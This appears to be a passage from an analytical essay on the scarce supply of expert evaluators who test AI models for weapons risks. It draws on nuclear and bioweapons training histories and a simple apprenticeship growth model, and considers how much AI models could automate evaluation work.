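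AISI could measure this by giving the exercise to 60 applicants it had rejected on their CVs alone. If 15 passed, its CV screen would be rejecting many capable people. It could then ask those 15 what they had been unable to list, and why. Marking the exercises would take its experts perhaps two working weeks, which is a lot for a small team but might save time in later hiring rounds.

### The public reaction

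Anthropic's chemical weapons job attracted wide attention in March 2026 after the BBC reported on it. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents a BBC programme on AI, asked whether it was ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about chemicals, explosives and dirty bombs. She pointed out that no international treaty covers this work and said, "All of this is happening out of sight." MyJoyOnline reported that other experts worried that such work gives AI tools information about weapons. Anthropic said the job was like others it had already created in sensitive areas.

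Some coverage made the job sound more alarming than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that the new employee would help train Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the duties Anthropic listed cover testing, policy and detecting misuse. Asking a model a question doesn't by itself teach it the answer. The test material could still leak, or a company could later use it in training, so the risk depends on how well companies protect what their experts write.

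Hare's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because outsiders can't judge whether the experts are doing useful work if they never see it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*, which covered the later openings, made the related criticism that the companies building the most dangerous technology also decide how to restrict it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires people who understand these harms to test its models before release, and that it names the exact harm in a job title because that helps it find the right candidates. Anthropic is therefore fairly open about which dangers it employs people to study, even if much of their work stays private. The publicity may attract applicants who had never heard of such jobs, or put off scientists who don't want their names in a story about dirty bombs. Nobody seems to have measured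 either effect.

### Plain scarcity explains much of this

We would expect employers to offer high pay and require long experience if few people had the right skills, whatever the reason for the shortage. A hospital that wants a senior heart surgeon also pays well and asks for years of practice, although medical schools teach surgery openly.

The advertisements don't show that employers are failing to fill their posts, either. A job board listed Anthropic's chemical weapons post on 28 April, six weeks after Semafor's report. OpenAI advertised its test-building post in January, and in July Axios found the company hiring a researcher in biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000. The posts may have been hard to fill, but the companies may instead have wanted several people, and senior scientific hiring is often slow.

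Low pay alone may explain vacancies in government. At the exchange rate in MyJoyOnline's report, AISI's highest salary of £145,000 is about $197,000, well below the bottom of Anthropic's range. The Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465 (at most about $70,000) for a post in its offensive security unit.

Secrecy may matter more before people apply, by limiting who can gain five or eight years of relevant experience. But much of that experience comes from defence laboratories and weapons inspectorates, where classification and the number of funded posts would keep most people out whatever biologists thought about information hazards.

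## How fast a field grows when skills pass from person to person

A physicist can't learn to design nuclear weapons at an ordinary university, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. New staff at the American weapons laboratories get a security clearance and then learn from older colleagues, which takes years. If evaluators had to learn the same way, their number would grow slowly even if companies and governments had plenty of money and applicants.

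### How weapons designers learn

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, asking only about unclassified topics such as how designers worked and what they needed to know. In the version reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), designers describe using computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would perform. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it.

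The computer programs were only approximate, so designers needed judgement about when to trust them. One designer tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and found it impossible. Younger designers learned it by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their computer results and their interpretations of experiments.

The interviewees said a new designer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. One thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy.

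The training time doesn't seem to have fallen much since. A physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design physics (Gibson, 2026, *Transforming learning*).

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of this testimony may be self-serving. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that no textbook or computer could replace their experience helped their case. The small number of designers is also weak evidence that apprenticeship limited the field, since the government paid for only a limited number of posts.

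The history of the Livermore laboratory is harder to dismiss. The US government founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the laboratories made it hard for them to learn in person. Livermore's first three tests failed or disappointed, and it had no success until March 1955. This was partly because it chose not to copy Los Alamos's designs. Still, a new organisation with money, talented physicists and a complete set of documents took about three years to produce a successful test.

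Foreign bomb programmes are evidence against the importance of personal contact. The British project included people who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet project had only documents from a spy, yet the British took five years from the start of their programme to their first test and the Soviets took four. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union may have devoted far more resources to the work, but personal contact with experienced designers evidently wasn't the main factor in how long a programme took.

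### How secrecy affected learning in bioweapons programmes

Biological weapons programmes had to hide from outsiders and often from their own staff. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, which summarises her research and Kathleen Vogel's, each stage of development, from research to large-scale production, needed different teams, which had to cooperate. If managers keep two teams apart for security, neither can easily learn why the other's work failed.

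In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that essential skills came from the workers' accumulated experience, and that money, equipment and written recipes could not replace them. The Soviet government moved core specialists as well as equipment when it transferred anthrax work from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*.

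Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, review Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, for which she interviewed people from the Soviet and American programmes. Both countries had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. In the Soviet programme, secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff to focus on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. Outsiders could not check the work, so faked results could go undetected for longer.

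But it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of bad management. The American programme also achieved little, which the book attributes to poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, suggests that fragmentation may even have helped the Soviet programme, because scientists scattered over a huge organisation could avoid some interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. So we can't tell from these histories how much faster people would have learned if the programmes had been more open.

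### Why evaluators may learn faster

An evaluator has to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, but she doesn't need to be able to build one herself. A microbiologist, for example, can often see that a procedure would fail without having tried it.

Judging can still require a lot of experience. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were asked about 150 to 200 times a month for each weapon system to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Similarly, an evaluator grading a nearly correct answer must decide whether the mistake would ruin the attempt or whether an attacker would notice and correct it. This judgment may take years to learn, though learning to write clear questions or run a benchmark should take much less time.

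Evaluators also get feedback quickly. An evaluator can put a new question to ten models in an afternoon and see whether it separates good models from bad ones. She usually can't check in a laboratory whether a dangerous answer would have worked, but she can compare her grades with those of other experts. By contrast, after the United States stopped nuclear tests, its weapons laboratories had to train scientists to maintain devices they couldn't test (Gusterson 2005).

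Closed training can reach several people at once. Los Alamos runs a three-year course in which 10 to 15 students spend up to 20 hours a week on classified material. Gibson reports that the laboratory has begun to put its classes online and has made more than 100 recordings of staff explaining what they know. For one new warhead, the laboratory organised the introductory material in one place, and it estimates that this saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching. That is about a week and a half of work, a small part of even a five-year training period.

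### The arithmetic of apprenticeship

Suppose a field has 100 evaluators, and 30 of them each train one newcomer at a time. Training takes two years, so 15 newcomers finish or drop out each year. If 70% of them finish and stay, the field gains 10.5 evaluators a year. If 8 of the original 100 leave in a year, the net gain is 2.5 evaluators, or 2.5%.

In general, yearly growth is

g = f × k × c / T − a

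where f is the share of evaluators who mentor, k is the number of apprentices each mentor takes, c is the share of apprentices who finish and stay, T is the number of years training takes, and a is the share of evaluators who leave each year. The example above has f = 0.3, k = 1, c = 0.7, T = 2 and a = 0.08. At 2.5% a year, the field takes 28 years to double.

If each mentor takes two apprentices and training lasts one year, annual growth rises to 34% and the field doubles in about 2.4 years. Both cases are hypothetical. With the same people and the same dropout rate, a field can nearly stagnate or grow rapidly depending on how many apprentices each mentor takes and how long training lasts, and nobody outside the testing organisations can see either number.

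In the slow case, the field is also close to shrinking. With the other numbers unchanged, it grows only if training takes less than about 2.6 years. If evaluators took five years to train, as weapons designers do, the field would shrink by 3.8% a year. With the same five-year training but three apprentices per mentor, it would grow by 4.6% a year.

The formula leaves out people who arrive already trained. If employers found 20 of them in the first year of the slow case, the pool would grow from 100 to 122.5. If they found 20 every year, the pool would double in a little over four years.

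The next table changes one thing at a time in the slow case. All its numbers are invented.

| Change to the slow case | Growth in the first year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Training takes one year | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Each mentor takes two apprentices | 13% | 5.7 years |
| 90% finish and stay | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Yearly loss falls to 4% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| 20 trained recruits every year | 22.5% | 4.3 years |

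Open courses would mainly reduce T, because newcomers would arrive knowing how to write a rubric, run a test and spot a question that a search engine could answer. They might also raise k, since a mentor who doesn't have to teach the basics can supervise more people. The NSA's Cyber Operations students already do years of open coursework before a short classified internship.

Public portfolios would mostly affect c, by helping mentors choose apprentices who are likely to succeed. They would also help employers find trained people who don't need an apprenticeship. They could raise or lower a, because a visible record makes it easier for an evaluator to find another testing job if her project ends, but also easier for a drug company to find her.

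Recruiting from other fields adds people directly, and Los Alamos is an extreme example of how well this can work. The first plans for the laboratory, in late 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. The laboratory was too new to have trained them all by apprenticeship, and most didn't need it. Los Alamos took people with useful skills, including an entomologist who was good at handling tiny samples, and gave each a narrow task. When its physicists struggled with a problem in fluid dynamics, a British expert on the subject helped them.

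A very secret organisation can grow extremely fast if other fields have already trained most of the people it needs. Testing organisations can also recruit this way, from government biodefence programmes and ordinary laboratories. But the supply is limited. If only 60 people could start work without much further training, recruiting 20 a year would use up the supply in three years unless other fields trained more.

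The formula also leaves out the time that mentoring takes away from testing. If each apprentice takes a fifth of a mentor's time and contributes nothing until she finishes, 30 apprentices in the slow case would use up the work of six full-time evaluators, while the field grew by only 2.5 people a year. A manager with a model to test next month could reasonably decide not to train anybody, but each such decision would leave the field smaller in the long run.

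We could attribute slow growth to professional norms only with evidence that training takes longer, or that mentors take fewer apprentices, because the material is hazardous.

### Real numbers from testing organisations

The best published figure for T, the training time, is the six months in which leading biosecurity experts learned to question Anthropic's model. If six months were enough to train a newcomer, the field would grow 34% a year even with one apprentice per mentor. But six months is closer to the time needed to train someone who is already a biosecurity expert.

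AISI's figure of about 20 people for its chemistry and biology team is a headcount at one time, so it doesn't show how fast the team is growing, how many members are mentors, or how many people have left. The apprenticeship limit on evaluators is therefore inferred from weapons laboratories and arithmetic, and has not been observed in testing organisations.

AISI, SecureBio and the AI companies could change this by publishing how many evaluators they had at the start and end of the year, how many joined with previous experience, how many were in training, and how long new staff needed close supervision. None of these figures would help an attacker. The organisations should combine their data, because individual teams are too small to give reliable rates. If 2 people out of 20 left in a year, the long-run annual rate of loss could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

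### How much testing people will want

Whether 2.5% growth is too slow depends on how quickly demand for testing rises. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic released two leading models, OpenAI began rolling out another and Google announced a fourth, according to reports by 9to5Mac, Reuters, AFP and 9to5Google. On an index that the research group Epoch AI (2026) compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

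A team can run an existing benchmark on a new model in hours with few experts, so frequent releases don't necessarily require more evaluators. Rising scores are a bigger problem, because someone has to replace the tests that have become too easy, and the people who can do this take the longest to train.

New commitments will also require staff. Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers starting in 2028. If auditors mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan, they will need lawyers and accountants more than virologists. If they also have to judge whether the company's biology tests were good, each audit team will need at least one person who could have built such a test. If there were five companies and each audit took two weeks of that person's time, one evaluator could do all the work in ten weeks a year.

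Embedded evaluators would need much more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026). If each company hosted four full-time weapons-risk evaluators, a pool of 100 would take about three years to produce those eight people in the slow case. The companies could fill the places immediately by taking people from existing testing groups, but those groups would have fewer people to build tests and train newcomers.

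Embedding could also speed up the training of evaluators. Outside evaluators would work next to the people who know the models best, and junior ones could learn a great deal if the companies let them come along. Both companies could reserve some places for trainees, which would probably increase the supply of evaluators more than filling every place with experienced evaluators.

Suppose, for illustration, that demand for expert work on tests grows by 20% a year while the pool of evaluators grows by 2.5%. After four years, there would be about twice as much work and only 10% more people. To keep up, each evaluator would have to do about 17% more work every year. They couldn't sustain that for long by working as they do now, but they may be able to work differently.

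### Whether AI models can do the evaluators' work

AI models already grade answers against rubrics. They can also write much of the software that runs a test, draft questions, suggest wrong answers and look for ambiguous wording. If these jobs take up most of an evaluator's week, automating them could reduce the number of evaluators needed by more than any change in training could add to the supply.

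The time a model saves depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Suppose an evaluator spends 40% of her time on work that a model can't take over, such as deciding which obstacle would stop a real attacker or checking a doubtful answer key. Even if a model did everything else instantly, she could get through only 2.5 times as much work. The 17% yearly increase from the illustration above would use up that gain in just under six years. If the share that needed a person fell to 10%, the limit would be ten times as much work, enough for more than 14 years.

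Grading is a good place to start saving experts' time. In the trial run of the bacterial-weapons benchmark, 15 experts produced roughly 3,000 to 6,000 ratings of 942 responses. If a model had graded all the responses and three experts had each checked the same random sample of 100, the experts would have needed to produce only 300 ratings. If they had found no mistakes in the sample, the model's error rate would probably have been below 3%. But a 3% error rate would still mean about 28 misgraded responses, and one of those could be the most dangerous in the set. Experts would therefore also have to check every response that the model graded as borderline or especially harmful, which would reduce the time saved.

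Models can also make mistakes that human graders wouldn't. A model that has learned a false laboratory rule may write a question based on it, mark the wrong answer as correct, and give full marks to another model that has learned the same rule. Using models from different companies would help only if they made different mistakes. A team that shares SecureBio's worry about questions ending up in training data could draft its questions with an open-weight model on its own computers.

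The history of weapons design gives some reason to doubt how far automation will go. Computers became enormously more powerful between the 1940s and the 1980s, but designers still said they needed judgement to interpret the results. George Mason University (2024), summarising Ouagrham-Gormley's view, says that even AI doesn't remove the need to learn from other scientists, because new tools create problems that require new kinds of expertise. However, the designers' programs could only calculate, whereas a current AI model can explain an answer, criticise a question and suggest why two graders disagree, so it may be able to take over some of the judgement. The best models have also improved greatly since January 2024.

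Automation could speed up training but leave fewer jobs for beginners. A student could get a model to criticise fifty of her questions in an evening, while a busy mentor might manage five in a week. If the criticism was good, T would fall and each mentor could take more apprentices. But newcomers have usually learned by doing simple work for experienced people, such as grading easy answers and fixing badly worded questions. If models do all of this work, employers may have little reason to hire beginners, and nobody will be ready to replace the experts who check the models' grades.

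Mentors could prevent this by having trainees grade a set of answers before seeing the model's grades, then discussing every disagreement. This would use some of the time that automation saves, but the trainees would learn where the models go wrong.
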